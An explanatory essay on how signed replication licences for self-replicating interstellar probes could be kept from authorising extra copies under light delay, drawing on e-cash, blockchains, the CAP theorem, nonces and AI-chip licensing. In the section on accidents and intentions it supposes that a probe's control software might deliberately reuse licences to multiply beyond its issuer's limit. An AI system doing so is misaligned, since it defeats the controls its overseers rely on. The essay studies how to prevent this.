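# Stopping one replication licence from authorising many probes when star systems cannot share a ledger

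## Replicating probes, signed licences and the problem of copying

A self-replicating probe is a spacecraft that builds working copies of itself from material it finds at its destination. The builder is the parent and the copy is the daughter. The main attraction is that the number of craft grows exponentially. According to the concept study *Near-Term Self-replicating Probes* (2020), this would allow rapid exploration of space or a rapid start on building infrastructure there. The theory goes back to the mathematician John von Neumann, who showed that a machine carrying a complete description of itself can copy that description into another machine and so reproduce. *More Recent Developments*, a chapter on the history of self-replicators, records that the physicist Frank Tipler applied the idea to interstellar travel in 1980 and called such craft von Neumann probes.

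Nobody has built a self-replicating probe. Marinko (2026), in *A Metallurgist's Doubts About Self-Replicating Probes*, argues that the main obstacle is manufacturing. A 1980 NASA study assumed that a replicating system could make roughly 90 to 96 per cent of its own parts and would receive the rest from home. Marinko objects that the remaining few per cent include the parts that are hardest to make, such as semiconductors. This affects licensing because a device that checks licences needs a computer. A probe that can make everything except chips can build daughters only until its stock of chips runs out, which already caps their number. Licences start to matter once probes can make chips too, or carry many more chips than their designers want them to use.

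### Why designers might want a cap

In 1983 the astronomer Carl Sagan and William Newman argued that a prudent civilisation would never build replicating probes, because a mutated line might attack the home world, or escape every limit on its reproduction and convert the galaxy's matter into more probes. Tipler had already acknowledged the danger in 1980, but argued that engineers, unlike evolution, can build in restrictions that stop a mutated daughter probe from ever working. Wiley (2011), in *The Fermi Paradox, Self-Replicating Probes, and the Interstellar Transportation Bandwidth*, recounts the exchange, sides with Tipler, and suggests that a simple checksum, a short number computed from stored data that stops matching once the data change, might be enough.

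Tipler's answer covers mutation but not the copying of permissions. A checksum detects errors in a blueprint, but a perfect copy of a valid permission has no errors to detect. Better error correction only makes such copies more reliable.

Later writers mostly assume that somebody will build the machines, and they ask how to limit them. Ellery (2022), in *Curbing the fruitfulness of self-replicating machines*, argues that the machines' economic value makes it unrealistic to expect nobody to build them, and proposes safeguards including a counter that shortens with every replication. Sagan and Newman feared that there would be some 10<sup>47</sup> probes after 150 generations. Ellery (2025), in *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System*, argues that this fear is unwarranted because designers can combine error correction with a limit on the number of generations.

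There is also a case for capping replication even when probes work exactly as their owners wish. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) argues that if anyone may keep whatever they can reach and defend, settlers have a reason to race and may waste much of what they are racing for. It proposes that every departing probe carry a superintelligent AI enforcer, which would let no further probe leave the new system without a copy of the same enforcer. The essay argues that the enforcer should be on board because punishment across interstellar distances comes far too late. A replication licence rests on the same reasoning but requires much less of the onboard machinery, which only has to check a message before construction begins.

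Physical dependence could impose a cap as well. Freitas and Merkle (2004), in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, describe a "vitamin architecture", in which the machine needs some ingredient that its surroundings do not supply, and a "broadcast architecture", in which the constructors hold no plans and act only on instructions from a central computer. They consider the broadcast design inherently safe, since a constructor cut off from the computer can do nothing. Both designs make the probe depend on outside deliveries, and between stars every shipment or instruction takes years. A constructor with enough memory could also record the broadcast and replay it, which would bring back the copying problem. A licence reduces what must be delivered to one short message that the probe can carry.

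The nearest thing to a precursor is a set of guidelines for molecular nanotechnology that the Foresight Institute completed around 2000, with Freitas and Merkle among the drafters. The guidelines recommend encrypting a replicator's blueprint so that any copying error scrambles it, generating audit trails, making devices depend on broadcast transmissions, and programming termination dates into them. None of these measures is a permission that is used up when one copy is made. There appears to be no published protocol for signed replication licences on probes, so evidence on how well possible remedies work comes from other systems, chiefly digital payments, distributed computing and chip security.

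### One licensed replication, step by step

A digital signature is a string of bits that lets other people check where a message came from. NIST's *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)* (2023), the US federal standard, describes the procedure. The signer holds a private key, which is a secret number, and a matching public key. A hash function condenses the message into a short digest, and the signing algorithm combines the digest with the private key to produce the signature. Anyone who has the message, the signature and the public key can then check that the holder of the private key signed the message and that nobody has altered it since.

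A replication licence is a signed message that permits a stated number of copies, normally one. In the simplest scheme, a licensed replication would work as follows.

1. The issuer, meaning whoever holds the private key and grants licences, writes a message to the effect that its holder may build one daughter, signs it and transmits it.
2. A probe receives the message and stores it.
3. The probe's verifier, a component that keeps the construction machinery locked, recomputes the digest and tests the signature against the issuer's public key, which the probe has carried since it was built.
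4. If the signature is good and the terms cover the request, the verifier unlocks the machinery. Otherwise construction does not start.
5. The parent builds the daughter, installs a verifier and the issuer's public key in it, and loads its memory.

Signatures suit this job well. The verifier needs no contact with the issuer at the moment of checking, and it holds no secret. Someone who captures a probe and reads out its entire memory obtains a public key, which is useless for forging licences. (NIST stresses that everything depends on the signer keeping the private key secret. A leaked key would let a thief write any number of new licences, which is a different failure from using one licence many times.)

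The difficulty appears after step 5, because the licence has not changed. Written as a function, the check is

Verify(public key, message, signature) → accept or reject.

A probe verifies a licence using only the message, its signature and the issuer's public key, so the same licence passes every time, in any probe that holds that key. A valid signature establishes who issued the licence and that its wording is intact, but not how often anyone has used it. The issuer cannot fix this by changing the message, because its contents are set before the first use.

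Licence reuse occurs when all probes together build more copies from one licence than it permits. If one probe builds two copies from a single-copy licence, that probe's own records show the reuse, but if two probes hold the same licence and build one copy each, each probe's own records look correct.

Small excesses in reproduction compound over generations. Ellery models a population in which every probe keeps reproducing as *P* = (1 + *r*)<sup>*i*</sup>, where *r* is the number of offspring per probe in each generation and *i* is the number of generations. If each probe builds one daughter per generation, as the issuer intends, there are 2<sup>13</sup>, or 8,192, probes after 13 generations. If each probe instead builds two daughters on each licence, there are 3<sup>13</sup>, or about 1.6 million, nearly 200 times the intended number. The excess would be larger if probes built more than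 two. A licence that names no particular probe and is copied into every daughter's memory could authorise an unlimited number of descendants.

### The same problem in digital money

Designers of electronic cash faced this problem decades ago. Like a replication licence, a digital coin is a signed message, so its holder can keep a copy after paying with it and use the same coin in a second payment, which is called double spending. The recipient can verify every signature on the coin but cannot tell whether an earlier owner has spent it elsewhere.

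One response is for the merchant to contact the bank before handing over the goods. The bank keeps a central list of spent coins and refuses any coin on it. Bitcoin replaces the bank with a record that many computers maintain jointly, but the recipient still depends on everyone agreeing about which payment came first. *Self-replicating seedbox servers using programmable money* (2026) ties replication on Earth to such a record. It describes server software that pays for each new copy of itself in real Bitcoin and runs the copy on a rented commercial machine. Copying is limited because the Bitcoin network, which the software can reach whenever it reproduces, would reject a second payment with the same coin.

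Payment systems that must work without such a connection have relied on tamper-resistant hardware. A smartcard stores the coins or the account balance, and lowers the balance with each payment. Its owner cannot easily read or rewrite its contents. Because the card holds both the money and the record of spending, the system is only as secure as the card is against tampering by its owner.

Another approach is to let the second payment go through and catch the cheat later. In some digital cash protocols, a coin hides the spender's identity if it is spent once and reveals it if it is spent twice, so the bank can identify the offender after receiving both payments. This deters cheating, provided that the bank can still reach the offender and a penalty can compensate for the damage.

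All three have counterparts for probes. A verifier could consult a record of used licences, keep its own record in protected hardware, or leave evidence for a later audit. Two features of replication make the problem harder than it is for money.

A parent probe that accepts a used licence gains a daughter and loses nothing. The harm falls on the issuer or on the inhabitants of other star systems, who may learn of it much later or never. By contrast, a merchant who accepts a spent coin loses money, and so has every reason to insist on the check and to complain when it fails. The hosting company paid by the server software described above has the same incentive. Nobody present when a probe replicates has an interest in refusing a used licence, so the probe must be built to refuse it.

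A parent probe also builds its daughter's verifier, the device that will do the checking, whereas shoppers do not make the merchant's terminal or the bank's smartcards. The parent installs the public key that the verifier will trust and writes the first contents of its memory. It could install a different key, or hand over an old licence with a memory that has no record that the licence was used. Trusting a thirteenth-generation probe therefore means trusting every builder in its line of descent.

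### Accidents and intentions

Some reuse would be accidental. Suppose that a probe builds its daughter, marks the licence as used, and then loses part of its memory to radiation. If it restores itself from a backup made before construction, the licence appears unused and the probe builds again without breaking its rules. Damage to the mark alone would have the same effect. An issuer who transmits a licence several times to ensure that one copy arrives also creates duplicates that relays and receivers could mistake for separate grants.

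Such restorations might be routine on a long mission. Marinko notes that engineers have almost no experience of machines working for more than about 50 years, whereas an interstellar crossing could take tens of thousands, with radiation damage accumulating throughout. Wiley is more hopeful about data, pointing out that computers already refresh and copy enormous quantities of it with a negligible rate of undetected errors. This is good evidence about corruption, but a restored backup can be accurate in every bit and still be out of date.

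Someone who wants more probes than the issuer allows may reuse a licence deliberately. This could be an operator, a settler who has taken control of a probe, or the probe's own control software if it has acquired such an aim. Deliberate reuse can happen in the same ways as accidental reuse, such as by restoring an old backup or sending the licence to a sister probe, but it requires different protection. Designers can make accidents rarer with redundant memories that are unlikely to fail together. An attacker looks for a procedure that defeats all the memories at once and, having found it, can repeat it at every star. The older debate offers little help with this, as Wiley lists the deliberate release of a runaway probe as a possible scenario but sets it aside because neither Sagan and Newman nor Tipler had it in mind.

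### What a working verifier can and cannot do

Any assessment of whether a licence can resist copying must assume that verifiers work as designed. Each verifier holds the right public key, performs its check correctly and keeps construction locked if the check fails. Each parent probe gives its daughters verifiers that do the same. No licence can restrain a probe built without a verifier.

This assumption is demanding. Forethought wants its onboard enforcers to be so reliable that the expected number of failures, over all civilisations and the whole future, is far below one. Wiley estimates that exploring the galaxy takes about as many replications as there are stars, roughly 100 billion. If each replication has a probability *ε* of producing a faulty verifier, the expected number of faulty ones is 10<sup>11</sup> × *ε*, so *ε* would have to be well below one in 100 billion. Wiley thinks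 comparable reliability is attainable, because a human body goes through some 10<sup>16</sup> cell divisions in a lifetime and many people never develop cancer. The comparison probably makes the probes look safer than they are, because neighbouring cells and immune defences can destroy a cell that starts to divide out of control, while a faulty probe may have nothing around it for light-years.

Even if the assumption holds in full, a licence can still be reused. The assumption guarantees that a verifier applies its rule correctly to the information it has, but that information may be incomplete or out of date. If two flawless probes at different stars carry the same single-copy licence and no message passes between them, both verifiers will accept it under the simple scheme.

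## Why light delay defeats a shared ledger, and when waiting for one is possible

Two verifiers at different stars could avoid both accepting the same licence if they consulted a shared ledger, a single record of used licences that every verifier agrees on. The simplest kind is a registry with one operator, which works like the bank's list of spent coins. Before unlocking the construction machinery, a verifier sends the licence's serial number to the registry. If the number is already listed as used, the registry refuses. Otherwise, it lists the number and returns a signed approval.

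The registry must check for the licence number and record it in a single step that no other request can interrupt. Otherwise it could approve two requests that arrive together, because the number would be missing both times it checked. This way the registry approves each licence only once, however many copies exist. The verifiers don't need to contact one another, but each must be able to reach the registry and keep construction locked until the answer arrives.

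### Blockchains and the speed of messages

A blockchain does the same job without a single operator. Many computers, called miners, each keep a copy of the record and compete to extend it. *Hypothetical Problems concerning the Theory of Relativity on Cryptographic Currency Implementations* (Ladha, 2016) describes how this works in Bitcoin. A miner collects recent transactions into a block and tries one number after another until the block's hash falls below a set target. This takes an enormous number of attempts, but anyone can check the result at once. Each block contains the hash of the block before it, and honest miners add to the longest chain they have received. They leave out any payment that conflicts with one already in the chain, so a single chain never contains two payments with the same coin.

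But different miners can briefly have different chains. If two of them finish blocks at almost the same time, the chain splits, and it stays split until one branch grows longer and the miners abandon the other. *Double Spending Analysis of Nakamoto Consensus for Time-Varying Mining Rates* (Doger, Ulukus and Akar, 2024) explains how an attacker can also split the chain on purpose. The attacker pays a merchant and secretly mines a rival branch in which the same coin goes back to the attacker. Once the merchant has delivered the goods and the secret branch is as long as the public one, the attacker publishes it. Some miners switch to the new branch, and the merchant's payment may disappear. To protect themselves, merchants wait for several more blocks after the payment, which makes it harder for the attacker to catch up.

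Bitcoin can work this way because its messages travel much faster than its miners produce blocks. Doger and colleagues cite a measurement in which half the computers on the network received a new block within 6.5 seconds, and the average delay was 12.6 seconds. Bitcoin aims for one block every 600 seconds, so miners spend only about 2 per cent of their time working from an out-of-date chain. According to *GHAST* (2020), a proposal for faster blockchains, if the delay were not much shorter than the interval between blocks, miners would find many blocks while another was still spreading, and those blocks would not lengthen the chain.

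Wasted blocks also make attacks easier, because an attacker who mines alone wastes none. Dembo, Tse and colleagues (2020), in *Everything is a Race and Nakamoto Always Wins*, worked out exactly how much. The chain is secure if

β < (1 − β) / (1 + (1 − β)λΔ),

where β is the attacker's share of all mining power, λ is the rate at which all miners together find blocks, and Δ is the longest time a block takes to reach every honest miner. The product λΔ is therefore the number of blocks that miners find during one message delay. When it is close to zero, the attacker needs half of the mining power. When it is 1, 38 per cent is enough, and when it is 10, only 9 per cent. Blake, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous and Generalized Proof of Security of Bitcoin Protocol*, found an error in the earlier proof, which had wrongly treated the race between the two chains as a random walk. They repaired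 the proof, and its conclusion survived: the honest miners win in the long run if their chain, slowed by the full delay, still grows faster than the attacker's.

With ten-minute blocks and a ten-year delay, miners would find about 526,000 blocks per delay, and an attacker with roughly two millionths of the mining power could rewrite the record. This is a worst case because it assumes every honest miner is ten light-years from every other. Miners around the same star would hear from each other quickly and build one chain, but miners around another star would build a different one, and the same licence could appear in both.

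### Proposals for money beyond Earth

One remedy is to make blocks less frequent. Ladha modelled a single cryptocurrency for the entire universe, with users as points in a network joined by links of known light-travel time. The interval between blocks would have to grow with the diameter of the network. Ladha concluded that a universal decentralised currency is infeasible, and that separate currencies with exchange rates between them would work better.

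Some of the paper's details are weaker than its conclusion. For two planets orbiting the same star, Ladha recommends a block interval longer than the average of their orbital radii, measured in light-travel time. For Earth and Mars this gives about ten and a half minutes, half the time a block would need to cross between them when they are farthest apart. Most blocks from the smaller mining community would arrive too late to count. Ladha notes that if Earth had most of the mining power, nearly all successful blocks would come from Earth, and miners there could shut out transactions from Mars. A replication ledger would favour old, populous systems in the same way, and a newly arrived probe would have almost no influence over it.

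Puente and Puente (2025), in *Bitcoin as an Interplanetary Monetary Standard with Proof-of-Transit Timestamping*, work through the Earth–Mars case. A message takes 3 to 22 minutes one way, depending on the planets' positions, and they judge synchronised mining impractical. Their rough model puts the chance that a new block is useless at 1 − e<sup>−d/b</sup>, where *d* is the delay and *b* is the average interval between blocks. Taking *d* as the longest round trip, 44 minutes, they find that keeping useless blocks to 5 per cent requires an interval of about 14.7 hours. They present this as a heuristic, not a proof, and using the one-way delay instead would halve the answer. The same calculation gives one block every 400 years for two stars ten light-years apart, and one every four million years for a galaxy 100,000 light-years across.

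They therefore leave Bitcoin as it is on Earth and give Mars a separate chain, whose coins correspond one for one to coins on Earth. A group of known operators would produce blocks on Mars, and the two planets would settle accounts later. Relays along the way would sign receipts recording when each message passed, to help resolve disputes over whether a payment arrived before its deadline.

Local settlement works because each unit of value is usable on only one planet at a time. A licence could similarly be tied to one star system. However, the Martian ledger also relies on several operators on Mars who can check one another's work. A probe that has just reached an uninhabited system is alone, so the local ledger is just the probe's own memory, and anyone who controls the probe also controls the ledger.

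### Two verifiers that must answer too soon

The CAP theorem, a general result in computer science about this difficulty, states that no system spread over several sites can guarantee consistency, availability and partition tolerance together. Consistency means that all sites agree on the shared data. Availability means that every request to a working site receives a response. Partition tolerance means that the system keeps operating when messages between sites fail to get through. Eric Brewer proposed the theorem in 2000, and Seth Gilbert and Nancy Lynch proved a version of it in 2002.

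To see why this matters for licences, suppose that stars A and B are ten light-years apart, that a probe at each star holds a copy of the same single-copy licence, and that each verifier must answer a request within one year. There are three cases to compare.

1. Only the probe at A asks to build a daughter. The licence is valid and unused, so a working system must let the verifier at A accept it.
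2. Only the probe at B asks. For the same reason, the verifier at B must accept.
3. Both probes ask at about the same time. Nothing sent from B can reach A within the year, so the verifier at A has exactly the information it had in case 1, and it accepts. The verifier at B has exactly the information it had in case 2, and it accepts as well.

One licence has now produced two daughters, although both verifiers worked correctly. Faster computers or stronger signatures would make no difference, because each verifier lacks a message that has not had time to arrive. Having each verifier toss a coin before accepting would not help much either, because both would still accept in a quarter of such cases, and a lone probe with a valid licence would be turned away half the time. The argument fails only if one of its conditions changes, for example if the issuer makes the licence valid only at A in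 advance, or if the verifiers may wait longer.

Kleppmann (2015), in *A Critique of the CAP Theorem*, gives a proof with the same structure. One computer stores a new value, but a second computer reads the old one because every message between them is lost. He then extends the example so that all the messages arrive, but only after both computers have responded. The second computer still returns the old value, because late messages cannot change a response already given. This version is closer to the interstellar case, in which messages may be perfectly reliable but arrive years after the decisions they were needed for.

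There may be no fact about which probe asked first. According to special relativity, if light could not have travelled between two events, observers moving at different speeds can disagree about their order. In Ladha's example, a rocket passes two planets at 98 per cent of the speed of light. On the rocket's clock, a signal leaves one planet 1.10 seconds before an explosion on the other. For the planets' inhabitants, the explosion comes 1.04 seconds before the signal. A rule that only the first use of a licence counts therefore needs a convention for deciding which use is first. Lee, Bateni and colleagues (2021) note in *Quantifying and Generalizing the CAP Theorem* that computer systems on Earth often timestamp each event and treat the order of the timestamps as the order of the events. A registry uses a simpler convention, counting whichever request reaches it first as the first.

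*The Digital Euro and Its Token-Based Offline Modality*, Jager's 2025 opinion for the European Data Protection Board, applies the CAP theorem to a proposed digital euro that people could spend without a connection. Consistency here means all devices share a correct view of the money in circulation, which rules out spending the same money twice. Availability means two people can always pay each other immediately. Partition tolerance means payments work when the devices are cut off from the rest of the system. An offline currency needs availability and partition tolerance by definition, so Jager concludes that it cannot guarantee consistency while devices are offline. The devices can restore consistency when they reconnect.

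Reconnection comes too late for probes, because correcting a list of used licences does not remove the extra daughter, which may have built daughters of its own by then.

Jager also points out that the CAP theorem covers systems whose parts only exchange messages over a network, not systems that also use secure hardware. In the example above, the trouble began with two probes holding usable copies of one licence. A tamper-resistant chip that really did prevent a second usable copy would stop case 3 from arising, without faster communication. The theorem therefore rules out one way of preventing reuse, in which the verifiers rely on messages alone and must answer before the messages can arrive.

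### Slow agreement and impossible agreement

Gilbert and Lynch's theorem does not rule out a shared ledger between stars. As Kleppmann observes, they require only that a response arrive eventually, with no time limit. If every interruption in communication eventually ends, a system can stay consistent by waiting, and it still counts as available under their definition. The theorem in its original form holds only if an interruption can last forever, and light delay between stars is finite.

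Dembo and colleagues' security condition for blockchains can also be met for any finite delay, provided that blocks are rare enough. A galactic blockchain with one block every four million years would be physically possible.

Lee and colleagues make the trade-off measurable by replacing the idea of a broken connection with a delay of known length. If local processing takes negligible time, their result is

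waiting time = message delay − tolerated inconsistency,

with a minimum of zero. The tolerated inconsistency is the length of time for which two sites may disagree about the shared data. When the delay becomes infinite, either the wait or the disagreement must become infinite too, which is the CAP theorem. At ten light-years, two verifiers that must never disagree have to wait ten years before answering. If they may disagree for up to ten years, they can answer at once.

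Licence verifiers cannot tolerate any disagreement between their records, because even a brief one is enough for two probes to use the same licence, and there is no satisfactory repair. They therefore have to wait for the full delay, whereas web services often accept some disagreement because users dislike waiting and operators can repair most conflicts afterwards. With copies of the licence at many stars, verifiers would have to wait for news from the most distant one, and a full cross-check would take about a round trip across the whole network.

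In practice, whether a probe can wait for a registry's answer depends on whether it would have been idle anyway. Interstellar flights are slow compared with light, and a probe may need a long time after arrival before it can copy itself, so the answer could arrive in the meantime.

### How far away a registry can be

Suppose a parent probe *R* light-years from the registry launches a daughter towards a star *D* light-years farther out. The daughter will need a licence to reproduce when it arrives.

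1. At launch, the parent sends a request to the registry. The request takes *R*/*c* years to arrive, where *c* is the speed of light, or one light-year per year.
2. The registry replies immediately and aims its answer at the destination star. That star is *R* + *D* light-years away, so the reply takes (*R* + *D*)/*c* years.
3. The daughter travels at speed *v* and arrives *D*/*v* years after launch. It then spends *T* years on preparations before copying starts.

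The answer arrives in time if (2*R* + *D*)/*c* is no greater than *D*/*v* + *T*. Rearranging gives the greatest distance at which the registry causes no delay:

*R* ≤ (*c*/2)(*D*/*v* + *T* − *D*/*c*).

A daughter travelling 10 light-years at a tenth of the speed of light takes 100 years to arrive. With 500 years of preparation, the bracket comes to 100 + 500 − 10 = 590 years, so the parent can be up to 295 light-years from the registry. The table shows how the result changes with other assumptions.

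| Distance to new star (*D*) | Speed (*v*) | Preparation time (*T*) | Greatest distance from registry (*R*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 light-years | 0.1*c* | 500 years | 295 light-years |
| 10 light-years | 0.1*c* | 0 years | 45 light-years |
| 10 light-years | 0.5*c* | 10 years | 10 light-years |
| 10 light-years | 0.01*c* | 0 years | 495 light-years |

The figure of 500 years comes from *A Self-Reproducing Interstellar Probe* (Freitas, 1980), one of the earliest detailed designs. It describes a fusion-powered craft that cruises at about 12 per cent of the speed of light and lands a 443-tonne package on a moon of a giant planet. The package takes 500 years to build a factory, which then produces one new probe every 500 years, so a generation lasts about a thousand years. The first flight, to Barnard's Star some six light-years away, would take 51 years including acceleration and braking. The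 flight and the factory building together take about 550 years, which allows a registry about 270 light-years from the parent.

*T* also depends on which activity the verifier locks. The 500-year figure assumes that the probe needs permission to start making a daughter but not to build its factory. If it needed permission for the factory as well, *T* would be close to zero and the limit would fall from the table's 295 light-years to 45. If the verifier locked only the last stage of the daughter's assembly, *T* could approach 1,000 years and the limit would rise to about 545 light-years. But the later lock is riskier, because an operator who defeated it would already have a working factory and a nearly complete probe.

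Freitas intended the design to show that such a probe was plausible, not as a blueprint, so the build time is only a rough guide. Faster manufacturing or faster engines would reduce the registry's distance limit, because the scheme depends on the probes being slow. As *v* approaches the speed of light, the flight contributes nothing and the limit falls to *T*/2 light-years.

The formula also assumes that messages get through. Centauri Dreams, a website about interstellar flight, describes a 2011 proposal by John Mathews in which successive generations of probes form a communications network, using lasers with a range of a few hundred astronomical units (the distance from the Earth to the Sun) per link. Mathews expected such a network to update every generation of probes in much less time than the probes take to travel. But ten light-years is about 630,000 astronomical units, so at 300 units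 per link the messages would need some 2,100 relays. If a request or reply were lost, the verifier would have to stay locked while the daughter asked again, which would take another round trip of 2(*R* + *D*)/*c* years. The registry must also last until the request arrives. At the 295-light-year limit, that is almost three centuries after the launch, and the reply reaches the daughter three centuries after that.

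Within these limits, a registry could supervise a large region. There are roughly 0.004 stars per cubic light-year near the Sun, so a sphere with a radius of 295 light-years contains about 400,000 stars, though that is only a few millionths of the stars in the Galaxy.

The scheme becomes much less attractive farther out, because *R* increases with every generation while the flight and preparation times stay the same. If the parent were 50,000 light-years from the registry, the reply would reach the new star about 100,000 years after launch, but the daughter would be ready after 600 years and would have to wait for the rest. A line of probes advancing outward in steps of 10 light-years, with Freitas's build times, would cover 50,000 light-years in about 5.5 million years without a registry, but would take about 250 million years if each generation had to wait for an answer from home. The contrast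 is sharper for faster replicators. *Near-Term Self-replicating Probes* cites an estimate that probes travelling at a tenth of the speed of light could produce millions of copies across the Milky Way in about half a million years, while a single exchange of messages across the Galaxy would take 200,000 years.

Parents could reduce the wait by sending their requests earlier, since each year of notice adds half a light-year to *R*. In Freitas's design, a parent that sent its request on reaching its own star would gain about a thousand years of notice, adding 500 light-years to *R*. But it would have to choose its daughter's destination long before it could build the daughter. Requests made many generations ahead would amount to licensing probes that do not yet exist.

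Even if the registry answers promptly, its approval is another signed message, so it can be copied and reused just as the licence can. The approval limits replication only if it is tied to one request and the verifier rejects it for any other.

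## Nonces: making each licence answer a fresh number

To tie a licence or an approval to one request, the signed message must contain something unique to that request. A number is enough. The issuer can number its licences while each verifier keeps a list of the numbers it has accepted. Alternatively, the verifier can generate a number and reject any licence that does not contain it. People often confuse the two schemes because the licences look the same, but the schemes behave very differently once someone copies a licence to another star.

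### Serial numbers and lists of used licences

If the issuer writes a serial number on each licence before signing it, a verifier can check licences as a registry does, but only against its own list. If somebody presents the same licence again, the verifier finds the number on its list and refuses. Security engineers call this kind of reuse a replay.

Prepaid electricity meters work this way. The customer buys a token, a string of digits that adds credit to the meter. According to the STS Association, the industry body behind a standard for these meters, each token contains the minute in which the seller generated it, and the meter uses this number to tell whether it has already accepted the token. The number has 24 bits, enough for almost 32 years of minutes. The count started at the beginning of 1993 and ran out on 24 November 2024, after which the meters would have rejected new tokens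 as old ones. Utilities therefore had to clear every meter's memory. They also had to give each meter a new key, because with an empty memory it would accept old tokens again. Engineering News' *Industry body pioneers awareness programme to upgrade vending systems* reported that somebody had to visit every meter.

Nobody could visit probes in this way. Running out of numbers is easy to avoid, since 16 more bits would have lasted about two million years. Guaranteeing that a list survives is harder, and any event that empties it makes every licence on it usable again.

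A verifier can save memory by storing only the highest number it has accepted and refusing any number that is not higher. Spacecraft already protect their radio links this way. CCSDS's *Space Data Link Security Protocol* (2024), a report from the committee that sets data standards for space agencies, explains that the receiver accepts only increasing sequence numbers, so a recorded command fails when an attacker sends it again. The method also rejects some legitimate messages. If a later command gets through first, the spacecraft may refuse an earlier one when it is retransmitted. Similarly, a probe that used licence 8 before licence 7 arrived could no longer use licence 7.

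Neither method works across several isolated verifiers. If *n* verifiers each receive a copy of licence 7, each finds no 7 in its own records and allows one daughter, so a licence meant for one daughter produces *n*.

Web servers have the same difficulty. The IETF's *The Transport Layer Security (TLS) Protocol Version 1.3*, the standard that secures most web connections, lets a returning visitor send data before the server has replied. An eavesdropper can record that first message and send it to another server. The standard requires each server to accept the message at most once, which limits the number of replays to the number of servers. Where servers cannot share a consistent record, the standard's best protection is to make one group of servers responsible for each visitor's ticket and have all the others refuse it.

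In *Vouchsafe* (2026), a design for signed permissions that devices can check offline, the same tokens also give the same result at every verifier. The design relies on cancellation notices and short lifetimes to stop old permissions from working. Neither helps much between stars, because a cancellation notice travels no faster than any other message, and a lifetime long enough for an interstellar delivery also leaves plenty of time for copying.

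Replication makes this worse because every daughter is another verifier. If daughters start with empty lists, two single-copy licences allow unlimited growth. Every probe can use each licence once, so each generation is twice as large as the one before.

Parents could pass their lists on, but this helps less than one might expect. Suppose a probe has *k* unused single-copy licences, and each daughter receives copies of all the licences and of the parent's list at that moment. The first daughter then has *k* − 1 licences that it can still use, the second has *k* − 2, and so on. If *F*(*k*) is the total number of probes that can result, including the original,

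*F*(*k*) = 1 + *F*(*k* − 1) + *F*(*k* − 2) + … + *F*(0) = 2<sup>*k*</sup>.

Ten licences, meant for ten copies, could therefore produce 1,023.

The STS Association's *what is a tid* explains that manufacturers fill a new meter's memory with the date of manufacture. As a partial remedy, a new daughter's verifier could likewise treat every licence issued before its own construction as used. It would then reject its parent's old licences, provided the parent set the date honestly. But it would also reject licences that the issuer had sent ahead for the daughter, and the remedy would not address copies sent between existing probes.

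### Numbers generated by the verifier

In the other scheme, the verifier generates a nonce, a number that it will use only once, and stores it as pending. It sends the nonce to the issuer, which includes it in the licence and signs the whole message. The verifier then accepts the licence only if

Verify(public key, message, signature) = accept, and nonce in message = pending nonce.

After accepting a licence, it erases the pending nonce, so its next request needs a new one. Security engineers call this a challenge–response exchange. The Open University's *Network security* course presents it as a way for a recipient to make sure that nobody is replaying an old message.

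Suppose the verifier at star A generates the nonce 58213 and receives a signed licence containing it. Somebody copies the licence to star B, where the pending nonce is 90467. The signature is still valid, but the numbers differ, so the verifier at B rejects the licence without contacting A. Changing 58213 to 90467 would invalidate the signature. The verifier at A would also reject a second use without contacting B, because 58213 is no longer pending there.

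The argument about two isolated verifiers does not apply here because the issuer commits the licence to one verifier by signing that verifier's nonce. The drawback is that if the probe at A is destroyed before it builds anything, the probe at B cannot use the licence in its place.

Duplicate messages also become harmless. An issuer can transmit the licence a hundred times to make sure it arrives, because every copy contains the same nonce and only the first to arrive will work. If the probe repeats its request with the same nonce, the issuer can safely sign it again.

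### Petrie's licence block for AI chips

The closest engineering designs come from proposals to control the use of AI chips. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes the general approach, called offline licensing. Each licence expires after a set amount of computation, and the chip then shuts down or slows down until its operator obtains another.

*Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using a Firmware-Based Design* (Petrie, 2024) proposes a version that existing chips might be able to run after a software update. It relies mainly on numbered licences. As a fallback, chips without secure permanent memory would send out a request containing random data and wait for a regulator to sign it. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) makes this exchange the main design. It proposes placing thousands of small circuits, called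 security blocks, throughout each chip. Each block controls some simple but essential function and works as follows.

1. The block generates a nonce. The chip collects the nonces from all its blocks and sends them out, probably through its owner.
2. The authoriser, who plays the part of the issuer, signs a licence for that particular nonce and returns it.
3. The block checks the signature against a public key built permanently into its circuitry, and checks that the licence matches its current nonce.
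4. If both checks succeed, the block raises its usage allowance by a set amount.
5. Each operation lowers the allowance by one. At zero, the block stops performing its function until it receives another licence.

The design treats everything outside the block as untrusted, including the circuits that carry nonces and licences around the chip. These circuits can lose or copy messages but cannot make an old licence match a new nonce. Each block is also small, at about 40,000 transistors by Petrie's estimate, so 10,000 of them would use about half a per cent of the 80 billion transistors in an Nvidia H100.

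In a probe, a single-copy licence would raise the allowance from zero to one, and starting a daughter would return it to zero. Petrie's allowance also returns to zero whenever the chip loses power, which barely inconveniences the owner because the blocks receive new licences about twice a day. But a probe that lost power between accepting a licence and starting construction would have to repeat an exchange that might have taken decades. Its designers could keep the allowance in permanent memory instead, but they would then have to protect that memory too.

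### The chance that two nonces match

The scheme depends on nonces never repeating, and Petrie gives two ways to achieve this. A block can draw a large random number or join its identity to a counter that goes up with every licence.

Random numbers can repeat by accident. Petrie recommends 128 bits, which allow 2<sup>128</sup>, or about 3.4 × 10<sup>38</sup>, different values. If the authoriser has already signed 36 × 10<sup>12</sup> licences, the chance that a new nonce matches one of them is

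36 × 10<sup>12</sup> / 2<sup>128</sup> ≈ 10<sup>−25</sup>.

The number of licences comes from assuming a million chips with 1,000 blocks each, and two licences per block per day for five years. Those figures multiply to 3.65 × 10<sup>12</sup>, so the chance should be about 10<sup>−26</sup>. The error makes the design look slightly worse than it is.

This is the chance for one new nonce. The chance of a match somewhere among all the nonces is much larger, because any two of them might match. (For the same reason, a group of only 23 people has an even chance of including two with the same birthday.) For *m* random nonces of *b* bits, it is approximately

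*m*<sup>2</sup> / 2<sup>*b*+1</sup>,

as long as the result is small. Petrie's 36 × 10<sup>12</sup> licences give about 2 × 10<sup>−12</sup>, or two in a trillion, and the corrected number gives about 2 × 10<sup>−14</sup>.

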